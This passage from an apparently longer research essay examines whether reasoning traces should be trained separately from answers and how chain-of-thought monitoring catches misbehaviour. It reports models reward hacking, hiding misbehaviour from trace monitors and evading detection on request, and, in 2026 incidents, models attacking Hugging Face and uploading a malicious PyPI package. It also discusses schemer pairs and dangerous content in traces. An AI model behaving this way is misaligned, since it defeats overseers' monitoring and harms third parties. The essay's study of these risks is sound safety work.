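Suppose a model refuses a request half the time overall, but 95% of the time after a particular trace. If the model refuses, that trace contributes log(0.95/0.5), or about 0.64. A trace that leaves the chance of refusal at 50% contributes nothing. The method needs no labels or judge of whether the reasoning is polite or safe, so it changes p(z|x) without training the reasoning to match anyone's preferences.

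Preferences can also enter a trace through training data. Developers often begin a new model's training with traces written by an older one, and Redwood Research warns that the new model could then partly inherit any habit the older one had of concealing its reasoning. To keep preferences out of the new model's traces, a developer therefore has to know how earlier models wrote those examples, as well as what the new model's judges can see.

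## Does a model reason more accurately when its reasoning is trained separately?

Separate training might save a few points of accuracy on hard problems, but the evidence is indirect. DeepSeek and Qwen both saw small losses in accuracy after training reasoning models to be more readable or more generally useful. Neither company's results show whether using another model to write the answer would have avoided those losses. One model can often make good use of another's reasoning trace, but it may sometimes give a wrong answer even when the trace contains the correct one.

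### DeepSeek's rewards for the trace and the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two reasoning models made from the same base model. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. It rewarded correct final answers and the use of tags to mark off the reasoning, which it did not otherwise constrain. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

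For the other model, R1, the researchers added a reward for keeping the trace in one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

A trace with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones would earn 0.9 if the target language were English. The researchers tested the effect of this reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The reward kept traces in one language, whereas the model trained without it mixed languages more as training went on. Mathematics scores held steady with the reward, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer readable traces. The drop in coding scores is fairly direct evidence that rewarding a trace for something other than correctness can lower accuracy, but it comes from one small model, and a rule about language is much simpler than a judgement of whether reasoning is helpful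 or safe.

DeepSeek based its helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It based its harmlessness reward on the whole response, because the reasoning could also contain harmful material.

Leaving the reasoning trace out of the helpfulness score didn't fully protect accuracy. In one training run that Guo and colleagues report, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. They warn that long training on preference rewards can cause this, and they used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. A Codeforces score depends on the finished program, so we can't tell from it whether the reasoning got worse or the model stopped following it.

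### Why comparing R1-Zero with R1 settles little

The table shows scores for R1-Zero, three intermediate versions of R1 (Dev1 to Dev3) and the final R1. Dev1 was trained to imitate a few thousand readable traces, and Dev2 is Dev1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward. Dev3 was fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, and R1 then went through a last round of reinforcement learning that included preference rewards.

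| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
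| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero beat R1 by 9.3 points on CNMO and 4.3 on GPQA, but R1 was 15.9 points better on LiveCodeBench and slightly better on AIME. These scores don't isolate the effect of preference training, because the two models also differ in their data, their reinforcement learning and the style of their traces. DeepSeek went back to the base model twice while making R1, first to teach it readable traces and later to fine-tune it on the 800,000 samples.

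The step from Dev3 to R1 is more informative, because only that step used preference rewards. Every score in the table rose, including those for mathematics and programming. That stage also used verifiable rewards, which may have hidden some damage, but the preference rewards didn't cause a large net loss, even though the safety reward applied to the reasoning trace.

### Small losses in Qwen3

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives a more useful set of scores for one continuous training run. The team first trained Qwen3-32B to reason, mainly with verifiable rewards. They then fine-tuned it to work both in a thinking mode, where it writes a reasoning trace, and in a non-thinking mode, where it answers at once. To protect its reasoning, they used traces the model had written itself. The last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20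 kinds of task, with rewards from automatic checks, reference answers and a reward model fitted to human preferences.

These are the scores in thinking mode:

| Test | After reasoning training | After merging the two modes | After general reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (corrected exam questions) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
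| CounterFactQA (noticing false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Arena-Hard (chat quality) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |

The model got slightly worse at hard mathematics and programming, but improved or barely changed on nearly everything else. The team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the loss to make it more versatile.

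Preference training can't have caused most of the drop in mathematics, since 1.9 of the 2.4 points were lost when the team merged the modes, before it used any preference rewards. The remaining half point could easily be chance, because AIME 2024 has 30 problems and, with 64 runs of each, the difference between two scores has a sampling error of up to about 1.2 points. The LiveCodeBench score fell 1.2 points after merging and another 1.5 after the last stage, so general reinforcement learning may have made the model somewhat worse at programming.

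The table also gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a two-model design could preserve. If the version from before the merger had written the traces and a second model had turned them into answers without error, accuracy would have been 2.4 points higher on AIME and 2.7 points higher on LiveCodeBench. But that earlier version was far worse at noticing false premises and using tools. A model that only writes up the answer could fix the format, but it would struggle to correct a trace that had accepted a false premise or called the wrong tool.

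### Qwen's separate Thinking and Instruct models

Qwen abandoned the hybrid design in July 2025, three months after introducing it. It released a Thinking model, which always writes a trace, and an Instruct model, which answers without one. According to Nebius (2025), a cloud computing company, the Qwen team said it had consulted its users and would train the two kinds of model separately "so we can get the best quality possible".

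The new Thinking model scored higher than the hybrid. Unsloth's *Qwen3 235B A22B Thinking 2507*, a repackaged copy of the model with Qwen's description, lists scores for both 235-billion-parameter versions. Scores rose from 71.1 to 81.1 on GPQA, from 82.8 to 84.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 92.7 to 93.8 on MMLU-Redux. However, Qwen had also spent those three months improving the model's reasoning in other ways, and it notes that the new version thinks for longer. The separation may therefore account for some or very little of the ten-point gain on GPQA.

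The split also has little to do with the two-model design, because it separates two products that each answer users directly. The Thinking model still writes both the trace and the answer with the same parameters, so a preference reward on its answers would affect its traces.

Even then, a careful trace doesn't guarantee a good answer. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, Willison (2025) asked a smaller Thinking model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. In its trace, the model seemed to consider where each part should go, but it drew a line with two dots, a rhombus and a pelican like a grey snowman. The Instruct version produced a better drawing. One drawing proves little, but errors of this kind arise between the trace and the answer, so improving the trace wouldn't fix them.

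### The case for a single model

How much accuracy a hybrid loses seems to depend on the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, fine-tuned two base models on 80,000 mathematics examples. They trained one version of each model only on examples with reasoning traces, and a hybrid version on a mixture of examples with and without traces.

| Base model | MATH500, traces only | MATH500, hybrid | AIME 2024, traces only | AIME 2024, hybrid |
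|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.7% | 86.1% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% | 72.2% | 40.7% | 10.0% |

The hybrid scores are for thinking mode. Wang and colleagues conclude that hybrid training leaves thinking ability unaffected, which roughly fits the results for Qwen but not for Llama. Only five-ninths of the hybrid's examples had reasoning traces, about 44,000 compared with the specialist's 80,000, and that difference could explain much of the loss in accuracy. When the researchers used 140,000 examples and taught reasoning first, a hybrid Qwen scored 86.8% on MATH500 and 32.7% on AIME, almost the same as the specialist. However, this hybrid started from a version of Qwen already trained for chat.

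Sharing parameters also helped the Qwen hybrid when it answered without a trace. In that mode it scored 77.4% on MATH500, compared with 53.1% for a model trained only to answer directly, partly because it still reasoned in its answers, which were about seven times as long. The experiment used only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show how preference training affects either design.

Many developers prefer a single model for practical reasons. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) explains that combining reasoning and chat in one model saves users from switching between two. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a hybrid, Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) argued that using one model simplifies infrastructure and training but may lower the best performance a company can achieve. It also suggested that a hybrid may have more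 trouble judging how long to think.

DeepSeek moved in the opposite direction from Qwen. It first offered separate models for reasoning (R1) and chat (V3), then combined the two modes in V3.1. In 2026, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 were trained by developing specialist models separately, then teaching all their skills to one final model. Each skill can develop without interference from the others, but the final model still has to hold them all in the same parameters.

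Rewarding the trace doesn't have to lower accuracy either. A reward for sound intermediate steps gives a model more detailed feedback than a reward for the final answer alone, and could help it reason better. DeepSeek avoided such rewards for reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit neural reward models during long training. *SAVeR²* did reward the content of traces, and outside mathematics and coding it also rewarded whether the reasoning was sufficient. It reports that the method didn't compromise general reasoning, but the training also included practice in mathematics and coding, so the result doesn't show what the rewards on the trace contributed.

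### Handing a trace to another model

In a two-model design, the final answer can be wrong even if the trace is right. Let a be the share of traces that reach the correct answer, h the chance that the other model passes a correct answer on, and u the chance that it corrects a wrong one. Then

accuracy = a·h + (1 − a)·u

Based on Qwen3's figures, a separate reasoner would have raised the accuracy of the reasoning on AIME from 81.4% to 83.8%. If the model writing the answer never corrected a mistake, it would have to pass on at least 97.1% of the reasoner's correct answers to keep final accuracy from falling below 81.4%.

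*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) tests how well one model can use another's reasoning by giving it increasingly long portions of the other's trace. In some trials, the receiving model had to answer immediately. On AIME, it succeeded mostly when the trace already contained the answer. On MMLU-Pro, its own competence mattered more, which suggests that a weak model could answer such questions wrongly even when given good reasoning. On ZebraLogic puzzles, partial answers in the trace helped.

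In other trials, the receiving model could continue reasoning before it answered, and partial traces then improved its results on all the benchmarks. This is a problem for the two-model design, however, because preference training can again influence the reasoning when a preference-trained model does some of it.

*CoT-X* (2025) compares pairs drawn from eight DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, in which one model writes a reasoning trace and the other uses it to answer. Traces transferred best within the same family, probably because related models write and use traces in similar formats. The smallest models were sensitive to the quality and format of the trace. Pairing a 32-billion-parameter thinker with an answering model of 7 to 14 billion parameters kept much of the accuracy achieved when both models had 32 billion parameters.

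Some loss of information may be unavoidable when a second model writes the answer, because it receives only the text of the reasoning trace. A single model can also use the activations it computed while writing the trace, which may contain information it never wrote down. The second model can even leave out a doubt that the trace expressed, turning "probably 12, but I haven't checked the last case" into a confident "12".

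DeepSeek passed reasoning traces from one model to another when preparing training data. R1-Zero solved problems, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in the language of the question and produced a readable solution. In the prompt for the solution, DeepSeek instructed DeepSeek-V3 to stay faithful to the reasoning and not to solve the problem itself. DeepSeek used only traces that had reached the correct answer, so this process shows that dividing the work between two models is practical, but not that it improves accuracy.

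A biased reward can also make a single model give an answer that contradicts its own reasoning. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) examines models trained with a reward that favoured option A in multiple-choice questions. Some models calculated the right number in the trace but still chose A, in one case after explicitly rejecting it. Separate weights for reasoning and answering would protect the trace from such a reward, but wouldn't help the user if developers trained the answering model on the same reward.

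The most favourable result for separation comes from a different design. In *JEPA-Reasoner* (Liu, Chen and Woodruff, 2025), one module reasons in vectors instead of words, and another, the Talker, turns the result into text, so a mistake in the wording can't disrupt the reasoning. The 0.9-billion-parameter system solved about two and a half times as many school mathematics problems as an ordinary model trained on the same data (a 149.5% improvement). However, the two models may have used different amounts of computing power, and the comparison was of architectures, not preference training.

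### What a second model costs

The answering model has to process the whole trace before it writes anything. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens, the trace 5,000 and the answer 500, and computation per token is proportional to model size. A single 32-billion-parameter model processes 5,700 tokens. With two models of that size, the reasoner processes 5,200 tokens and the answering model 5,700, which takes 91% more computation than the single model. With a 14-billion-parameter answering model, the increase would be about 35%, and with a 7-billion-parameter one, about 13%.

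The extra delay should be much smaller, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one. If both models write 50 tokens a second and the second reads 5,000 a second, a 5,000-token trace takes 100 seconds to write and one second to read, and a 500-token answer takes ten seconds to write.

Both models also have to be in memory. At two bytes per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter model needs 64 gigabytes and the 7-billion one another 14. The developer has to train and test two models, and may need to retrain the answering model whenever a new reasoning model writes in a different style. Qwen originally merged its two modes partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running separate models.

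A fair test must give the single model the same amount of computation, since extra computation can improve accuracy by itself. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers from R1-Zero, its AIME score rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. That 8.8-point gain is far larger than the 2.4 points Qwen3 lost, although it took many times the computation of a single attempt.

### An experiment that would settle the question

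None of these studies compares a two-model design with a single model at equal compute after the same preference training. A suitable experiment would start with one reasoning model trained on verifiable rewards and make four systems from it:

| System | What preference training changes | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| One model, judged on its answers | Trace and answer | The loss that separation is meant to prevent |
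| One model, with trace tokens excluded from the update | Answer directly, trace only through shared parameters | Whether a cheaper remedy is enough |
| Frozen copy for the trace, trained copy for the answer | Answer only | The benefit of separate weights |
| Frozen copy for the trace, untrained copy for the answer | Nothing | The loss from the handover itself |

The three trained systems should use the same preference data and reach the same level of approval from human raters. Otherwise, a system could preserve its accuracy by learning less from the preference training. Researchers would need to check the conclusion of each trace as well as the final answer. They would also need to let the single models use any spare computing power for longer traces or extra attempts. The test should include some questions where the user holds a false belief and some harmless requests that look dangerous,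 because mathematics problems rarely lead a model to flatter or refuse.

The experiment would also need far more than the 30 problems in AIME. At around 80% accuracy, reliably detecting a two-point difference takes roughly 6,300 questions per system, or fewer if every system answers the same ones. Repeating the training several times would show how much of any difference was due to chance. If excluding the trace's tokens preserved as much accuracy as using separate weights, developers could get the benefit without running a second model.

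## Does an unfiltered reasoning trace make a model easier to oversee, and what does it risk?

Reading a model's reasoning trace makes misbehaviour much easier to catch, but grading the trace can teach the model to leave out evidence of misbehaviour. Both are good reasons not to apply preference rewards to the trace. But leaving traces ungraded doesn't ensure that they stay informative, and the traces of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, reveal less than those of its predecessor. Raw traces can also contain dangerous material that a developer would never allow in an answer.

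### Why a trace can reveal misbehaviour

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main argument for protecting traces. The 41 researchers who signed it include Kokotajlo and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They propose using an automated monitor to flag suspicious reasoning in each trace, so that the developer can block an action, substitute a safer one or look more closely.

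A model has to write down intermediate results to solve hard tasks. Nearly all frontier models use the Transformer design, which passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a high layer can return to a lower one only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. If, for illustration, the layers can carry out 10 dependent steps of reasoning for each token, a plan with 200 dependent steps has to pass through the written text at least 19 times. People can usually follow that text, because models learn to use words from human writing.

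Korbak and colleagues think the most serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, will probably need long reasoning, although they call this an open question. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning without needing to. A monitor can use that reasoning too, but can't depend on it as much, because a model can stop writing it out and still do the task.

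If the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, the model gains nothing by making the trace look good, so the trace can contain plans that a judge would penalise in an answer. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their training. The step-by-step reasoning that an ordinary chat model writes on request is weaker evidence, because training to look helpful and harmless has shaped that reasoning too.

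A trace is still an incomplete record, because some reasoning can take place in the model's activations without appearing in the text. A harmless-looking trace is therefore not strong evidence that a model is safe.

### How much does reading the trace help?

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In some, the researchers changed the task, for example by adding a hint, and checked whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the model. In others, they used problems with only a few possible solutions and checked whether the monitor could identify the steps the model had taken. The rest tested whether the monitor could predict a property of the outcome, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

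OpenAI's score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly passes. A monitor that catches 80% and passes 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read the trace did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Longer traces helped. Two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability.

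The main exception was Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy, where monitorability was very low. This may be because a model needs little reasoning to agree with a user. Traces seem least useful for detecting sycophancy, a fault that human ratings are known to encourage.

OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done something "sketchy". A monitor got more information when it could read the reasoning trace that preceded the reply than when it could read only the reply. This is fairly direct evidence that a model's reasoning can be more candid than its reply to the user.

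Making a model easier to oversee can reduce its capability or require more computing. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. A smaller model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its traces were easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the lost capability or extra computing a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

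Even a good monitor produces many false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a model carries out a million tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them. A monitor that catches 80% of those cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 10,079 alarms, of which only 80 are real. Korbak and colleagues note that such a monitor can still be useful if responding to an alarm takes little effort, such as having the model try again. It would be much less useful if a person had to investigate every alarm.

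Traces have also helped explain real incidents. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models autonomously attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, reading the traces was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*).

However, investigators can't take a trace at face value. Anthropic examined an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public source of most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote in its trace that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Investigators can't tell from the trace whether that belief guided the model's actions.

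### How rewards for answers can change the trace

Preferences can still shape reasoning traces when the judge doesn't see them. Besides the effect of shared weights, Korbak and colleagues point out that human raters who see the traces may let their reactions influence the scores they give to answers. Training with a reward model fitted to those scores can then instil the raters' taste in reasoning, even if the reward model never processes a trace. Fixing the flaws that traces reveal may also, over several training runs, select for models whose traces reveal less.

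The divergence penalty may also cause traces to misrepresent what a model does. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, told models about vulnerabilities in a coding environment and asked the models not to exploit them. The models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. Their traces matched their behavior in a run without the penalty, but not in a run with it.

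The formula for the penalty suggests a possible reason. Suppose the reference model would write openly about cheating in 1 trace in 1,000, and the model in training does so in half of its own. Each of those traces contributes about log 500, or 6.2, to the average divergence. The penalty is smaller if the model cheats but keeps its reasoning close to what the reference model would have written. Two runs are too few to establish this, but it is worth testing because developers use the penalty partly to protect a model's other abilities. They could test it by comparing a penalty on the whole output with a penalty on the answer alone.

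### What happened when graders saw the traces?

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's claim that the accidental grading it disclosed in May 2026 probably did little harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that could see traces scored 1.5% of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

OpenAI's main evidence was that seeing the trace had no easily measurable effect on graders' scores and that the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same monitorability score, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, deliberately grading traces did not change several of their properties, even though these experiments usually involved more affected samples than any of the released models did.

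Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements that an average score would miss. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be about 15 trajectories in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). Over a very large training run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

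The reviewer estimated that there was perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind. A monitor could probably still catch such a model when it planned a harmful action, but the developer would lose an early warning that the model had the goal.

OpenAI's comparison of graders can't rule this out. Graders that saw the trace agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders agreed when neither saw the trace and their prompts differed slightly. If those two disagreed 3% of the time, for example, the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect. Redwood Research calculated that, in a run of 10 trillion tokens, a 1% effect on the affected trajectories would involve up to 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more reinforcement learning than nearly all published studies of how quickly monitorability declines have used.

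Anthropic's accidents were larger, and Redwood Research criticised the company's processes more than the likely damage. Besides the two technical errors that exposed traces to the reward function, Anthropic had exposed the traces of Claude Opus 4, apparently because it had not clearly decided whether to avoid doing so. The larger technical error affected about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research thinks inspecting 100 random samples would probably have revealed it. Such an inspection would have had a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one affected sample. The smaller error affected less than 0.01% of samples, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

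These cases give little evidence that a small amount of accidental grading ruins a trace. They also don't show that grading is harmless, because the exposure was limited and nobody was trying to change the traces. Bakker and Anwar cite stronger evidence from deliberate experiments. Training a model directly against a monitor of its trace can teach it to keep misbehaving while writing less about it. Training that judges only outputs can have a similar effect, which may carry over to new tasks. Redwood Research also warns against focusing on accidental grading, because the ordinary training of answers may matter more.

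### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

Monitorability can fall even at a company that makes preserving it a research goal. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, while it was advising other developers to hide traces from their graders. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its trace. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

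Astra also has more control over what it writes in its trace than earlier models did. OpenAI had described their weak control as reassuring for safety, so Astra's greater control removes one reason to trust traces. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI told it to in tests. OpenAI found no sign that the model could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text, and concludes that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument about hard tasks. But as models improve, they may be able to do more reasoning without writing it down, and traces would then offer protection on fewer tasks.

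OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Lower monitorability makes such a count harder to interpret. If two models each misbehave 100 times, and a monitor catches 80 cases in one and 40 in the other, the second looks twice as well behaved. The improvement may well be real, since Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests and monitors can see its actions as well as its trace, but the number of flags alone doesn't prove it.

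Some critics blamed a change in the model's design. Kahn explains that part of Astra uses recurrent depth, in which information passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything. This can save a lot of computing, but it lets more reasoning happen outside the text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expects monitoring to become harder even without such changes.

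Kokotajlo answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not, and he called for an industry standard on monitorability with proper technical specifications. Measurements for such a standard already exist, since OpenAI has published data and code from its monitorability tests and added results for several older models to those models' system cards.

For now, OpenAI treats monitoring as an extra layer of protection behind training a model to behave well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitors that check all of the model's internal tool use and alert people who can stop the work. The company also says it needs ways to check alignment that do not depend on the trace.

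### Should developers train traces after all?

Developers who don't train the reasoning trace directly give up a chance to improve the reasoning itself. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that process supervision could make models reason more safely and help developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to judge. They write that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in alignment. They warn that an unconditional commitment to preserve traces in their current form could rule out better safety methods.

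Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the monitor contributes. Suppose a model attempts a serious violation in 10 of every million tasks and its monitor stops 80% of them, leaving 2. If process supervision cut the attempts to 4 but the monitor stopped only 60%, 1.6 would get through, a small improvement. If the monitor stopped only 40%, 2.4 would get through, more than before process supervision. A developer would also find it harder to know which case applied, because its records would not include undetected violations.

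In October 2026, Bakker and Anwar proposed another alternative to leaving traces alone, which is to reward them for helping to predict the model's output. The method focuses on the least informative traces, so improving traces that are already clear earns little reward. The reward changes only the trace tokens. A separate penalty on the output tokens discourages the model from changing what a given trace leads to, and therefore from inventing a private code. No monitor is involved in the training, so the model isn't trained to please or mislead a particular reader.

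In their main experiment, they first damaged the traces of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by training it to reason more briefly, as developers often do to save computing. They then tried to restore the lost information. An AI judge rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning behind the output) and legibility (whether a person could follow it). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two, so a rating of 4 for coverage and 1 for legibility gives a score of 2.

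| Test | Original score | After shortening | Loss recovered by the new training | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The method recovered between a quarter and a little over half of the lost monitorability while keeping most of the savings. On GPQA, the monitorability score rose from 3.48 to about 3.66. Making the reasoning more informative did not reduce accuracy on MMLU-Pro or AIME. Monitorability recovered least on AIME, where the problems were least like the science questions used in training.

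Bakker and Anwar also tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. On HarmBench, a monitor's balanced accuracy at predicting unsafe answers rose from 63.8% to 74.6% (guessing would give 50%), and the share of unsafe answers fell from 25.7% to 19.0%. The training can change what a model does as well as how openly it reasons. This is welcome if the behaviour improves, but it makes the method less neutral than it first appears.

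A trace can help a reader predict a model's output by stating the final answer, without explaining why the model chose it. The judge's higher coverage ratings suggest that the shortened traces did more than this. But the researchers ran controlled experiments on models that they or others had altered, and they haven't yet tested the method on failures that arise naturally in stronger models. The method is a promising repair for frontier developers to test, but it doesn't yet justify abandoning the rule against grading traces.

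### Would two models be easier to oversee?

Kokotajlo's design applies alignment training only to the Face, the model that answers, to protect the Shoggoth, the model that reasons. In *Why Don’t We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?* and related forum comments, Demski interprets Kokotajlo as expecting this training to make the Face censor or mildly deceive. If the Face is too simple to scheme by itself, the developer could detect a deceptive answer by comparing it with the Shoggoth's honest reasoning.

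Demski's main objection is that the two models may together form a capable schemer, even if the Face is too simple to plan on its own. The Shoggoth can write the plan, and the Face only needs to have learned to carry it out. If so, developers who use the pair to supervise or train other models run much the same risk as they would with a single deceptive model.

He also asks what a developer would do if a trace revealed deception. Training against the deception would make traces unreliable as evidence, so the company would have to discard the model or release it anyway, and it has a strong financial incentive to make excuses for releasing it. If it instead throws away the Face and aligns the Shoggoth directly, some of the deceptive reasoning may disappear while the rest becomes harder to see. Demski would prefer to keep deception out of the system throughout training, because he thinks it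 is hard to remove once a model has learned it.

He suggests instead using traces to pick out honest examples and training a new system only on those. This would use the evidence without penalising the original model for what it wrote. But it would still favour examples whose traces merely look honest, so a developer would need some other check on the selected answers.

Kokotajlo's side has a good reply to part of this, which is that hidden deception is worse than visible deception and a warning has value even if a company handles it badly. Demski accepts that an unreliable lie detector is better than none. He compares the trace to a child's diary, which may reveal something if the child has no reason to suspect a parent reads it. He objects to treating the design as a safety method for increasingly capable systems, though he has very low confidence in his view of what companies should do.

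Researchers could test the assumption about the Face by giving it tempting requests with no trace, or with a trace that contains no deceptive plan, and checking whether it still misleads users skilfully. If it does, the trace offers little protection. Even if it doesn't, they would still have to test the pair together to answer Demski. A simpler Face might also misunderstand the trace and lose correct answers, so the version that is easiest to oversee may not be the most accurate.

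### Dangerous material in raw traces

Developers who leave traces unfiltered can expect some to contain dangerous instructions. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 and found that some traces contained unsafe material even though the final answer was safe. Refusing to answer does little good if the user can read the instructions in the trace.

Hiding raw traces from users is the obvious precaution, and it may also keep the traces informative. Korbak and colleagues considered recommending that developers show traces so that users could notice and report problems, but they made no recommendation either way because showing them might backfire. A company that expects complaints or lawsuits over a trace that looks bad has a strong reason to train its traces to look safe, and that training could make them less useful for monitoring.

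Demski notes that users can't check whether a model is deceiving them about a particular question when only the company can read its reasoning. They have to trust the company to read the reasoning and act on what it finds.

A summary is a sensible compromise for many purposes. For the question about bleach, it could explain that the model had considered whether the user feared an accident or intended harm, and leave out the chemistry. If a separate model writes the summary, developers can give that model safety and preference training without changing the trace. But a summariser rewarded for pleasing users may learn to omit doubts, mistakes or signs that the model was flattering them. Monitors therefore need the raw trace, and so do outside investigators after an incident.

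Kahn notes that reasoning outside the text also makes a model harder for competitors to copy. A company can get similar protection by keeping a readable trace private, and its own monitors can still read it. But the company has to secure the stored traces, because anyone who stole them would get the dangerous material along with the evidence.

Developers of open models can't hide the reasoning trace, because anyone who runs the model can read everything it writes. They must either accept dangerous material in the trace or train the model to avoid it, as DeepSeek did when it applied R1's harmlessness reward to the reasoning as well as the answer. This training protects the public from that material, but it may also make the trace a less reliable guide to what the model will do.
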